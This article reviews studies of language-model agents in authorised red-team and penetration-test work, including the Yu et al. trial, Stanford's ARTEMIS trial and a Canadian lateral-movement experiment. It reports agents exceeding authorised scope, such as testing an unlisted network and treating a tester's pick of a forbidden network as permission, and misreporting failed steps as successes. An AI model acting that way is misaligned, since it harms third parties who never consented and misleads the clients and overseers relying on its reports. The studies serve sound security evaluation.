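# Using language models to run red-team operations, and the risks of delegating offensive security decisions to AI

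## What red-team operations are, and which decisions a model can take over

A red-team operation is an authorised, simulated attack that tests how well an organisation prevents, detects and responds to intrusion. The red team running it imitates a particular kind of criminal or spy by looking for a way in, trying to avoid notice and seeing how far it can get. Most of the staff who defend the network (the blue team) do not know it is happening. The *red team* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as people "authorized and organized" to attack an organisation as a possible enemy might. The exercise is meant to improve defence by showing the organisation what a successful attack would do to it and which of its protections work.

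Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help with nearly every part of this work. Some only suggest what to try. Others run as agents: the model acts through software tools in a loop, choosing each step from the result of the last. That raises the question of which decisions in an attack people can safely hand over. ("AI red teaming", in which testers probe an AI model itself for harmful behaviour, is a separate subject that shares the name.)

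Clients often confuse a red-team operation with a penetration test, and some order a red team because they assume it is the better product, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, a set of industry definitions from a UK certification body. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and prove weaknesses in a defined set of systems, such as one web application. The testers exploit what they find, or show that they could, and remove false positives before they report. They have little need to hide. A red team works towards a goal, such as reaching customer records, and any alarm it sets off on the way counts as a result. When the red team models its attack on the real criminals that a firm faces, often because a financial regulator requires it, the exercise is called a threat-led penetration test. Researchers who study language models mostly give them penetration tests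 or hacking puzzles, so they measure weaknesses found and machines reached far more often than stealth.

A red team uses the same methods as criminals, and only the owner's permission makes this lawful. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. A conviction can lead to two years in prison. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, so a client can authorise tests on its own machines but not on machines that someone else controls. The parties therefore put the permission in writing. The scope is the set of systems that the owner has authorised the testers to access and the actions they may take. The rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints established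 before the start of a security test", add forbidden actions, people to call and conditions for stopping.

### One engagement, from scope to report

In an invented example, a regulator asks an insurer with 900 staff for a threat-led test. The test follows the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to a scheme that has run since 2014. The guide divides the work into four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. Only four senior managers at the insurer, who form the control group, know about the test.

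The group first chooses the service that pays out claims as the target and excludes the payroll system, which belongs to a supplier that has not consented. A threat-intelligence firm then studies who might attack such a company and chooses an extortion gang. A separate testing firm simulates an attack by that gang.

In the second week the testers gain a foothold on a server that contractors use, and must choose their next step. They could search that server, try the document store beside it, or go back outside and look for another way in. They try the document store, and their tool reports success. They still have to judge whether the step really worked, and one tester opens the result and finds an error page. A few days later they find a better route, which leads towards the machine that sends out payments overnight. A crash there would leave policyholders unpaid, so the testers must weigh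 whether the step risks damage, and they phone the control group before touching anything. The group refuses permission. The testers instead show that the attack works on a spare copy of the machine. They then have to decide when to stop, since a week remains and other routes are still open.

At closure, someone must still decide what to report and how severe each finding is. The testing firm drafts the findings, the insurer writes a repair plan and the regulator supervises it. The severity rating affects how soon engineers act. They drop other work for a finding marked "critical" but can leave one marked "low" for a year.

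### Three levels of delegation

A model can take on any of these seven decisions at one of three levels. It advises when a person carries out every step. It acts after approval when it can carry out steps but needs a person's permission for each. It acts alone when it carries out steps and people can learn of them only afterwards. Some scales are finer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) has a separate level for a person who may veto an action but need not approve it, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the grades for self-driving cars into six levels, with full autonomy at the top as an aspiration. Three levels are enough to show when a person decides. Human approval can prevent harm because it comes before an action, while human review, a check of a finding or report after the model has produced it, can only correct the record.

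The best evidence on current practice comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 167 people with testing experience, nearly all in mainland China. Of these, 159 had used language models for testing in the previous year. Sixty of the 159 mainly gave the model a goal, a scope and constraints, then supervised while it planned and carried out the rest, though 46 of the 60 still had to step in.

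Yu and colleagues also ran a trial with 40 testers, sorted into 20 pairs of similar experience. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical, isolated company network. In each pair, one tester worked without a language model and the other could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers picked that model partly because it seldom refused to help with authorised testing. The results for the seven decisions among the 20 assisted testers were as follows.

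| Decision | Level in the trial | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What to target | People set goal and scope; the model acted alone in choosing machines | All 20 testers handed over the whole task at the start |
| Which step to take next | Acted alone between interventions | Testers stepped in 1,131 times, about once every eight and a half minutes |
| Whether a step worked | Acted alone, with some human review | Some errors surfaced only when a tester tried to repeat a result |
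| Whether a step risks damage or breaks the rules | Acted alone unless a person intervened | Testers restricted the model 243 times and approved its proposals 193 times |
| When to stop | Advised | The model reported that it had run out of paths; the tester chose whether to believe it |
| What to report | Drafted, with human review | All 20 used the model to prepare reports |
| How severe a finding is | Stayed with people | Two experts scored each finding and agreed on 115 of 128 |

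The model's logs for the same runs hold 106,593 records, or about 94 for each time a person intervened, so supervision was probably less close than an intervention every eight and a half minutes suggests. A log record is not the same as a decision, but the ratio gives some idea of how much people did not see.

The row on stopping doesn't show how differently two testers handled that decision. When the model told one tester that it had exhausted every path, the tester told it to keep looking and got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and gave up. Both testers were formally responsible for deciding when to stop, but the second in effect let the model decide.

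### Four kinds of error, and who pays for them

A false positive is a reported weakness or success that is not real. It wastes reviewers' time first, and then that of the client's engineers, who may spend days trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist. In the trial, experts checked 411 claimed findings from testers assisted by a model and 139 from testers working alone. They rejected 25.5% of the assisted claims and, based on the totals that Yu and colleagues give, about 19% of the others. The model therefore made the reports much longer and somewhat less reliable. Some rejected claims were real but duplicated another finding, so the valid finding rate, meaning the share of reported weaknesses that prove real when checked, was higher than these figures suggest.

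A missed finding is a real weakness within scope that the tester did not report. It harms the client and its customers, perhaps years later. The model helped on balance here. The assisted group found 58 weaknesses that nobody in the unassisted group found, while the unassisted group found 16 that nobody in the assisted group found. But 11 of those 16 were in the two most serious grades. The assisted testers also tended to use the same route. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application, while two unassisted testers got in through a gateway that no assisted tester managed to breach. If many testing firms come to rely on one model, they could miss the same weaknesses across all their clients.

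The third error, a false belief that a step succeeded, wastes the testers' time because they build further steps on something that did not happen. If nobody catches the error, the client receives a false positive. In one run, the model reported a suspected flaw in a password-reset function as an account takeover, although no reset had succeeded. Another tester working on the same flaw told the model to state that the attack was incomplete, and that report was accurate.

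An action outside scope can affect someone who never agreed to the test, such as a supplier, a neighbour or a stranger with a reachable server. The testing firm may then face legal trouble as well as an angry client. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 who worked alone. The assisted testers took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, and the others took eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but without them and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers still went out of scope, compared with two of 16 who worked alone.

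In one run, the model discovered an unlisted part of the network and began testing it without being asked. In another, it offered a forbidden network as one of several options, and the tester picked it. The model treated that choice as permission and carried on even after noting that the network was missing from the original scope, so the tester's approval made things worse. These results show that a human at the keyboard is not always enough to keep a model within bounds, though they come from one network and one model, and other set-ups may do better.

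### From advice to agents that run unaided

The earliest systems produced only text, so a human had to carry out their suggestions. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested three chatbots on 13 practice machines, with the work divided into 182 sub-tasks. Expert testers followed the chatbots' instructions exactly, even when they could see that the instructions were wrong, and reported the results back. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, completed 95 sub-tasks and broke into five machines. The most common cause of failure was that the chatbots lost track of earlier results and focused on the most recent ones. The second most common was incorrect commands, some of them for tools that do not exist.

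Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT, which splits the job among three sessions of a language model. One acts as the lead tester and keeps a tree of completed and remaining tasks. A second turns the chosen task into detailed steps, and a third condenses the tools' output. With this design, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 on its own. It only gave advice, and a person still had to carry out every step.

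*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces what came next through 81 papers, including two from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Researchers first gave the model direct access to the tools, in some cases as early as 2023, so it no longer needed a human go-between. Long tests then overloaded the model's working memory, so designers divided the work among several agents, typically a planner and some specialists. In the latest systems, the model learns by repeatedly attacking training machines, and software rewards it for outcomes that can be checked automatically, such as gaining administrator rights. A model trained this way can find methods that no human had demonstrated.

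For PrivEx-LLM, a system that learns to gain higher privileges on a Linux machine, He and colleagues list rewards for success, speed and good reconnaissance and penalties for invalid or repeated commands, but none of these concern scope or damage. That omission is harmless on a practice machine, but anyone who uses such a model on a client's network has to limit scope and damage by other means.

### The case for automation and the case against

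Supporters of using models in red-team operations point first to cost and the shortage of skilled testers. He and colleagues note that every phase of a test needs specialised skill, which makes testing expensive and hard to repeat as often as companies now change their software. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, running the model cost about 5% of what the testers earned, and the assisted group produced 173% more accepted findings in the same eight hours. Assisted testers found weaknesses on 5.7 machines on average, against 2.55 for unassisted testers, and 13 of the 20 reached the internal network, compared with three in the unassisted group. Supporters also argue that if a red team's job is to imitate real attackers, and real attackers already automate, a team that does everything by hand isn't imitating them accurately.

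Critics reply that the savings leave out the work of checking the model's judgements. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) argues that unless a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the operator must either trust judgements of unknown quality or send most of them to a person, which removes most of the benefit of automation. How much this matters depends on how much work a check takes compared with finding the weakness by hand, which can be measured.

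Damage is harder to quantify. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warned in 2008 that proving a weakness by exploiting it carries more risk than any other part of an assessment. One tester told Yu and colleagues that their team had slowed down full automation because current models are aggressive and hard to control, especially in long tasks where the client's business must keep running. Of the 167 people surveyed, 85% would keep humans involved even if a model could do the whole technical job. The trial only partly supports them. When the same model ran unsupervised, it went out of scope 73 times and never reached the internal network. Of the 20 supervised runs, 16 had fewer violations and four had more. Yu and colleagues conclude that the network should block forbidden targets, whatever the model or the tester decides.

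Letting an agent choose targets also complicates accountability. Liability under the Computer Misuse Act depends on what a person knew. When a tester attacks a stranger's server by hand, the question is whether that tester knew it was off limits. When an agent picks the server because of an option someone clicked an hour earlier, possibly nobody knew it was off limits, even though the agent broke into it. He et al. found no system that was formally guaranteed to stay within its authorised limits.

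Red-team tools built on language models are also dual-use, meaning that they serve authorised testers and criminals equally well. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, warn that language models may lower the barrier to sophisticated attacks. Supporters reply that criminals will build such tools anyway and that defenders gain more from having them in the open. Whether defenders gain more depends on who adopts the tools faster and who can act on the results, since a defender has to fix every working route into a system and a criminal needs only one. Deng and colleagues made PentestGPT's code public, and within nine months more than 6,200 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it.

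## The Stanford trial of AI agents and ten professionals on a live network

Yu and colleagues ran their trial on an isolated network, where a model that strayed out of scope could not harm anyone. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a university's live network and paid ten professionals to attack the same machines.

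The network belonged to Stanford's computer science department. It had about 8,000 machines in 12 address ranges, seven of them open to the internet. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, but there were also small connected devices and a few Windows computers. The university already scanned for known weaknesses every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Every tester started with an ordinary student account.

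The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals and security communities. Four of them had found critical weaknesses in applications with at least half a million users. The researchers asked each professional to work ten hours within four days and paid each a flat $2,000.

The professionals and the agents both had to stay inside the listed address ranges and do no damage. Professionals also had to stop and ask permission before taking a step they thought more likely to cause harm than to be useful. The agents' instructions did not include this requirement. The agents were instructed to identify disruptive attacks without launching them, so the model had to judge which attacks would be disruptive. People set the scope, and the agents made every later decision alone, although a person watching could end the run.

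### How ARTEMIS divides the work

The researchers tested six set-ups of existing agents and one system of their own, ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and helper agents. It first turns the task into a long to-do list. A supervisor model then works through the list and launches a helper agent for each promising lead. In the trial, up to eight helpers ran at once, with an average of just under three. A separate module writes instructions for each helper, including advice on method and a reminder of what is out of bounds.

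When a helper appears to have found a weakness, the supervisor submits the finding to a checking module, which also runs on a language model. The module rejects anything implausible, out of scope or already reported. It then tries to reproduce the weakness. If that works, it assigns a severity and writes the report; if not, it returns the finding to the supervisor with an explanation.

ARTEMIS also does not let the model decide when to stop. Agents tend to declare their work finished early. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran for only 17 minutes, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), which one of the researchers wrote for the AI security company Gray Swan. CyAgent, a research system, finished in under two hours. When ARTEMIS's supervisor declares the work done before time runs out, the scaffold summarises progress,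 clears the model's working memory and starts another session. One tester in the trial by Yu and colleagues got the same effect by telling the model to keep looking.

Lin and colleagues tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 for everything. The other, a mixed version, rotated five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as supervisor and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours were scored, to make the comparison with the professionals fair.

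### Second place, with two false reports

The table gives the results for every person and agent that submitted something.

| Tester | Findings reported | Accepted as valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 13 (100%) | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | 11 | 9 (82%) | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 8 (100%) | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
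| Professional 4 | 13 | 13 (100%) | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| Professional 5 | 7 | 7 (100%) | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| Professional 3 | 7 | 7 (100%) | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 11 | 6 (55%) | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Professional 8 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Professional 9 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Professional 10 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
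| Professional 6 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version outscored five, one of them by 0.2 points. Three other set-ups submitted nothing. Claude Code and a research system called MAPTA refused the task, and another research system, Incalmo, stalled during early reconnaissance.

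The scaffold clearly mattered, since the same GPT-5 outscored five professionals inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. But on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside CyAgent, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. ARTEMIS seems to help a good deal on long, sprawling problems but little on short, self-contained ones. Some of that advantage may come from running longer, since Codex stopped after 17 minutes. In that time, it still found four real weaknesses and outscored two professionals who had ten hours.

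The professionals were clearly more accurate than ARTEMIS. They reported 71 findings in total, and the researchers accepted 69. One of the two rejected reports duplicated an earlier one by the same tester, so only one of the 71 was false. The mixed version of ARTEMIS made 11 reports, two of which were false. The GPT-5 version also made 11, of which four were false and one was a duplicate. Counting the duplicate as valid raises the GPT-5 version's rate of valid findings from 55% to 64%, still far below any professional's.

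### A score that ignores false positives

For each accepted finding, the researchers added points for technical complexity (TC) to points for severity (W), and a tester's total was the sum over all *n* accepted findings:

S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Severity was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. Complexity combined two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and one for how hard it was to exploit (E). In addition to the severity points, a tester received D + E for exploiting the weakness or D − 0.2E for only confirming that it existed. A critical weakness with D = 2 and E = 8 was worth 18 points to someone who exploited it and 8.4 to someone who only confirmed it.

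The formula doesn't penalise false positives, so a tester loses no points by reporting every suspicion. It subtracts points only for real weaknesses that a tester chose not to exploit, or could not. The complete list of findings in the paper's appendix shows that the mixed version's nine accepted findings add up to exactly 95.2 points, with nothing deducted for the two false ones.

Deducting points for false reports would have changed the ranking. A deduction of just over 2.6 points per false report would have put the mixed version behind Professional 2. If the deduction had equaled the points for each false report's stated severity, the mixed version would have lost 13 points and come fourth. The GPT-5 version would have lost 16 and beaten two professionals instead of five.

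ARTEMIS's lead over Professional 4 may be even smaller than the published totals indicate. The appendix lists six critical weaknesses for Professional 4, and that tester's findings add up to 72 severity points, but the results table gives 64. The extra eight points would bring Professional 4's total to 93.8, only 1.4 behind ARTEMIS.

The mixed version still performed well, coming second on severity points alone and third on the number of valid findings. Lin and colleagues also deliberately rewarded complex attacks, while ordinary penetration testing prioritizes weaknesses that are easy to exploit. A client who wanted a repair list might well have preferred Professional 4 to the overall winner.

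The appendix also lists each tester's original severity ratings beside the final ones. The professionals' ratings matched for 43 of their 69 accepted findings. ARTEMIS matched on 11 of 15 across its two versions, so on this small sample it was no worse at grading real weaknesses. The professionals' errors were mostly underestimates, with 19 weaknesses rated too low and seven too high. The mixed version of ARTEMIS tended to rate severity too high. It overrated three real weaknesses and underrated one, and it labelled its two false reports high and critical.

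### What a valid finding costs

The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, and 55% of its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Much of the press wrongly gave the $18 price for the version that came second. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) reports that the $18 agent beat nine of the ten professionals, and Desmarais (2025) made the same mistake in *For €15 an hour, an AI agent outperforms human hackers, study shows* for Euronews. The Wall Street Journal gave the right figure, just under $60, in an article that the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025) excerpts.

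Cost per valid finding is a better comparison than hourly rate, because testers differ in how much they find. Over 16 hours, the GPT-5 version cost $291.47 and the mixed version $944.07. Assuming steady spending, the ten scored hours cost about $182 and $590. A professional at $60 an hour would cost $600 for the same ten hours, and the professionals found 6.9 valid weaknesses on average. The $60 rate is based on salaries, which average about $125,000 a year for US penetration testers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a similar median for that occupation, $62.11 an hour.

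Those agent costs cover only model usage fees, not the time of the research team member who watched each agent from start to finish. These watchers were computer science students with some security experience, and the paper does not put a price on their time. One Stanford department pays graduate students $20 to $25 an hour, according to Stanford University's *Hiring a Graduate Student*. A company running an agent on its own network would probably want a professional to watch it. The last two columns assume $25 an hour for a student and $60 for a professional.

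| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With a watcher at $25 an hour | With a watcher at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | $182 | 6 | $30 | $72 | $130 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | $590 | 9 | $66 | $93 | $132 |
| Average professional | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | $87 | $87 |

Without a person watching, both versions are cheaper than a professional, and the GPT-5 version costs about a third as much per valid finding. With a professional watching, both cost about 50% more than the person they might replace. The mixed version is no longer cheaper than a professional once the watcher earns more than about $19 an hour, and the GPT-5 version once the watcher earns more than about $34. Even students can cost more than that, since Stanford's education school pays $54 an hour for graduate research work, according to Stanford GSE's *Open Jobs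 for Graduate Students*.

These figures treat all findings as equal, but five of the mixed version's nine were critical. Per critical finding, the mixed version with a $60-an-hour watcher costs about the same as the professionals, $238 against $222. The figures would also change if one person watched several agents. At $60 an hour, a watcher would have to cover two copies of the GPT-5 version, or four of the mixed version, for the agents to be cheaper than the average professional. But each copy can have up to eight helpers working at once, so four copies could have 32, and one person probably couldn't follow that many closely enough to stop a bad step in time.

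Clients also pay more for a tester's time than the tester earns in salary. The Wall Street Journal article gives $2,000 to $2,500 a day as a typical charge for a human tester, which is at least $250 an hour for an eight-hour day. If the tester and the person watching the agent each cost $250 an hour, a valid finding costs about $362 from a professional and $343 from the mixed version, only about $19 less. A finding from the GPT-5 version costs $447.

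Someone must also check what the agent reports. For every valid finding, the GPT-5 version produced 1.8 reports to check, the mixed version 1.2 and the professionals just over one. The trial did not measure how long a check takes. Whether an agent is cheap to use therefore depends much more on how much watching and checking it needs than on the price of the model.

### How the agents went wrong, and where they did better

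In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in to a system with a factory-set password. The login had failed and the system had sent back the login page, but with the standard web code for a successful request. A person using a browser would have seen the login page at once. ARTEMIS works mostly through text commands and could not operate graphical interfaces well, so it relied on the code.

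The checking module is meant to catch this kind of error but missed it, probably because repeating the login would have returned the same misleading code. A second check helps only if it uses different evidence, such as whether the agent can open a page that only a logged-in user can see.

ARTEMIS also missed a weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, which let anyone take control of a Windows machine through a web page. It reached the same product but reported only some minor configuration faults before moving on. The best professionals tended to investigate further after a first discovery, while ARTEMIS usually submitted its findings straight away, which in this case led it to miss the more serious weakness.

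ARTEMIS's reliance on text commands helped elsewhere. Six professionals broke into a management server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that current browsers refused to open the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they did not need a browser. ARTEMIS also had the advantage of running helpers in parallel, so it could send one to a promising lead immediately. Professional 2 noted a promising server early on, meant to come back to it and never did.

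Given this difference, a client could assign the tedious and awkward parts of a network to agents and leave the systems with graphical interfaces to people. However, the trial didn't test this arrangement, and agents have since become better at using graphical interfaces.

### What the hints revealed about missed findings

An agent can miss a weakness because it doesn't recognise it or because it lacks the skill to exploit it. To distinguish between the two, Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had the GPT-5 version look for each one again. They tried five levels of hint, from a detailed description to just the machine's name, and limited each attempt to two hours.

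ARTEMIS found the target in eight of the 20 attempts, and found each of the four weaknesses at least once. With the most detailed hints, it succeeded in three of four attempts. With the two vaguest levels of hints, it succeeded in only one of eight, although it submitted 20 findings across those attempts. The researchers conclude that the agent mainly struggles to recognise a weakness and can usually carry out the attack once it knows where to look. They also suspect that it moves on from a machine after finding something minor there, because attempts with more submissions were less likely to find the target.

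That conclusion seems right for the general pattern, but the individual results are noisy. The GPT-5 version found the remote-control weakness with a medium hint and with only the machine's name, but missed it with the fullest hint. (The paper's text contradicts its table here, listing medium and high hints as the successful levels.) With one attempt per level, luck can easily affect the result more than the hint does.

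Only someone who already knows about a weakness can supply a good hint, which is a problem for clients. A tester who has worked on similar networks might offer a partial one, such as a type of system worth revisiting, and the results suggest that this could recover some missed findings. Without such help, the client can't tell from an agent's report what the agent missed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of several testing agents, similarly found that every configuration missed many weaknesses, even the configurations with few false positives.

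The professionals also missed many weaknesses. Together the ten found 49 distinct ones, only two of which appeared in most of their reports. The most productive testers found 13 each, so each missed at least 36 that colleagues found. Ten hours is very little time for either a person or an AI agent to test 8,000 machines.

### How far the comparison reaches

The ranking is based on one run of each ARTEMIS version against ten people, and the researchers say the sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. They attribute the gap between the two versions to the strength of the models. But the versions also differed in whether the supervisor changed between sessions, and a second run of either might have ranked several places higher or lower. Professional 1, the winner, had done substantial reconnaissance before the timed trial began.

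ARTEMIS may have had a head start of its own. An appendix says the researchers studied Professional 2's work on this network and then designed a second version of the scaffold with that work in mind. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had indirect help from one of its competitors and could perform worse on an unfamiliar network.

Most penetration tests last one to two weeks. A longer trial might favour people, who could return to half-explored leads, or agents, which don't tire, but results from ten hours of work don't show which. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that its defences would normally have blocked, so the trial tested how well agents find weaknesses but not whether they can avoid detection, which a red-team operation depends on. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones get much further in simulated networks, so the number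 of findings is probably out of date. The error rates may be too, but a stronger model could still create more checking work if it submits more reports.

### A clean record under constant watch

Lin and colleagues report that no agent went out of scope or did anything unsafe during the trial. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, most assisted testers went out of scope. The Stanford scope was perhaps easier to follow because it was a plain list of address ranges. ARTEMIS also repeated the limits to its helpers, and its checking module rejected out-of-scope findings, but neither measure blocks a connection to a forbidden machine.

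The people supervising the agents provided the firmer protection. A student watched each agent's actions, and a member of the IT department watched the network's logs. They could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, so they had another option if one failed. ARTEMIS had closer oversight than most human testers get, although nobody approved its individual steps. Jones nevertheless writes that it worked for ten hours "without human oversight".

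The observers saw no agent go out of bounds, so the clean record did not come from their stopping bad runs early. But it comes almost entirely from two long runs, because the other agents stopped early or never started. An agent that went out of bounds in half of its runs would still produce two clean ones a quarter of the time.

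## The Canadian experiment on human-written and model-written attack plans

The agents chose their own route through the network in the Stanford trial, and mostly did so in the trial by Yu and colleagues. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) varied who did the planning. It compared agents that followed an expert's plan with agents that wrote their own task list and agents that received only a goal. Researchers from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

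### Three ways to divide the planning

All the tests ran on a simulated network of Windows machines. They began after the break-in, when the agent already controlled one machine and had to reach a protected file on another, a phase that security staff call lateral movement. Lateral movement suits a study of planning because its steps depend on one another. For example, an agent that fails to get an administrator's credentials usually can't carry out the steps that need them.

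In the simpler scenario, an administrator was logged in to the first machine and the file was one move away. The expert's plan had nine tasks. In the harder scenario, the agent started with more privileges but had to pass through an intermediate machine first, and the plan had ten tasks. Nobody defended the network in either scenario, according to *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team.

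In the first mode, the agent received the expert's plan, an ordered list of tasks with a test of whether each had worked. In the second, it received the goal and wrote the tasks and tests itself. In the third, it received the goal and whatever it could see from its first machine, so it had to survey the network before planning. The agent carried out every step without human approval in all three modes, so the experiment compares sources of planning and provides little evidence on how an agent that acts after approval differs from one that acts alone.

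The researchers tested five models from late 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale. A second copy of the same model acted as judge, comparing the output of each attempt with the test for that task and marking the task complete or incomplete. The agent could then move on, try again, change its plan or stop.

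### The expert's plan usually helped

The table gives the tasks that each model completed, according to the judge, in its best run.

| Model | Simpler: expert's plan | Simpler: own list | Simpler: goal only | Harder: expert's plan | Harder: own list | Harder: goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
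| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result | no result | no result | no result |

In the simpler scenario, three models completed the expert's entire plan in 17 to 33 minutes. Models given only the goal completed between 2 of 10 and 16 of 20 tasks. In the harder scenario, no model finished the expert's plan. The two Claude models got furthest, with 6 of 10 tasks, and the best result with only the goal was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 10 of 20. Lohrasbi and colleagues add that no agent reached the last three tasks in the expert's plan, which included reading the protected file.

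Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the clearest exception. In the simpler scenario, it completed 3 of 9 tasks on the expert's plan and 5 of 9 on its own. DeepSeek's model also did slightly worse on the expert's plan, though it made little progress in either mode. Results also didn't fall steadily as the model took over more of the planning. In the harder scenario, three of the four models completed a larger share of their tasks with only the goal than with their own list, possibly because the goal-only agents had to survey the network first and so planned around what they found.

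In the simpler scenario, models also needed much less computing with the expert's plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 17 minutes and 129,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to complete the plan, compared with 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens when given only the goal. This saving mostly disappeared in the harder scenario, where three of the four models used more tokens with the expert's plan than with only the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 515,000 tokens with the plan and 205,000 with only the goal. All these figures exclude the expert's time.

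### Why 16 of 20 is worse than 9 of 9

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 20 tasks in its own plan but never reached its goal, because the tasks it failed included getting an administrator's credentials and opening the target file. An agent that scored 9 of 9 on the expert's plan had carried out a complete attack, including reading the file and cleaning up afterwards.

A model that writes its own task list also influences its own percentage. If an agent completes an attack's eight easy steps but not its one hard step, it scores 8 of 9, or 89%. If it had split each easy step in two when it wrote the list, the same work would have scored 16 of 17, or 94%. The lists in the simpler scenario ranged from 9 to 20 tasks, so the percentages aren't comparable even between two models in the same mode.

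The table also overstates every model's performance, because the researchers ran each combination more than once and tabulated only the best run. An agent that finishes a plan in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of at least one perfect run in five (1 − 0.7⁵). The paper's text mentions scores of 0 of 20 that don't appear in its tables. The three perfect scores show that those models can complete the plan, but not how often, which a client would also want to know.

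A larger problem is that the expert already knew the solution when writing the plan. Lohrasbi and colleagues explain that the expert, a red-team specialist, designed the scenarios, solved them by hand and then broke the solution into tasks. A tester at the start of a real engagement couldn't write a plan like this because they don't yet know which weaknesses the network has. The plan's nearest equivalent in the Stanford trial is the most detailed level of hint. We therefore can't tell from the Canadian results how much of the plan's value came from human planning and how much came from knowing the answer.

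A fairer test would give the agent a general method. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) did roughly this by restricting an agent to a fixed tree of actions from established testing practice. In three comparisons, a self-guided agent completed 13.5%, 16.5% and 75.7% of sub-tasks and needed 86% to 206% more model queries than the agent with the tree. Structure seems to help even when it doesn't contain the solution. It can help some agents less than others, since one that already completes 75.7% of sub-tasks can gain only about 24 percentage points.

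### Carrying on after a failed step

The most serious decision error in the Canadian logs was continuing as though a failed step had succeeded. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes looking for an administrator's credentials and found none. The judge correctly marked the task as failed. The agent went ahead anyway with a password from a different machine, which didn't work on the new one, and the run ended without reaching the goal.

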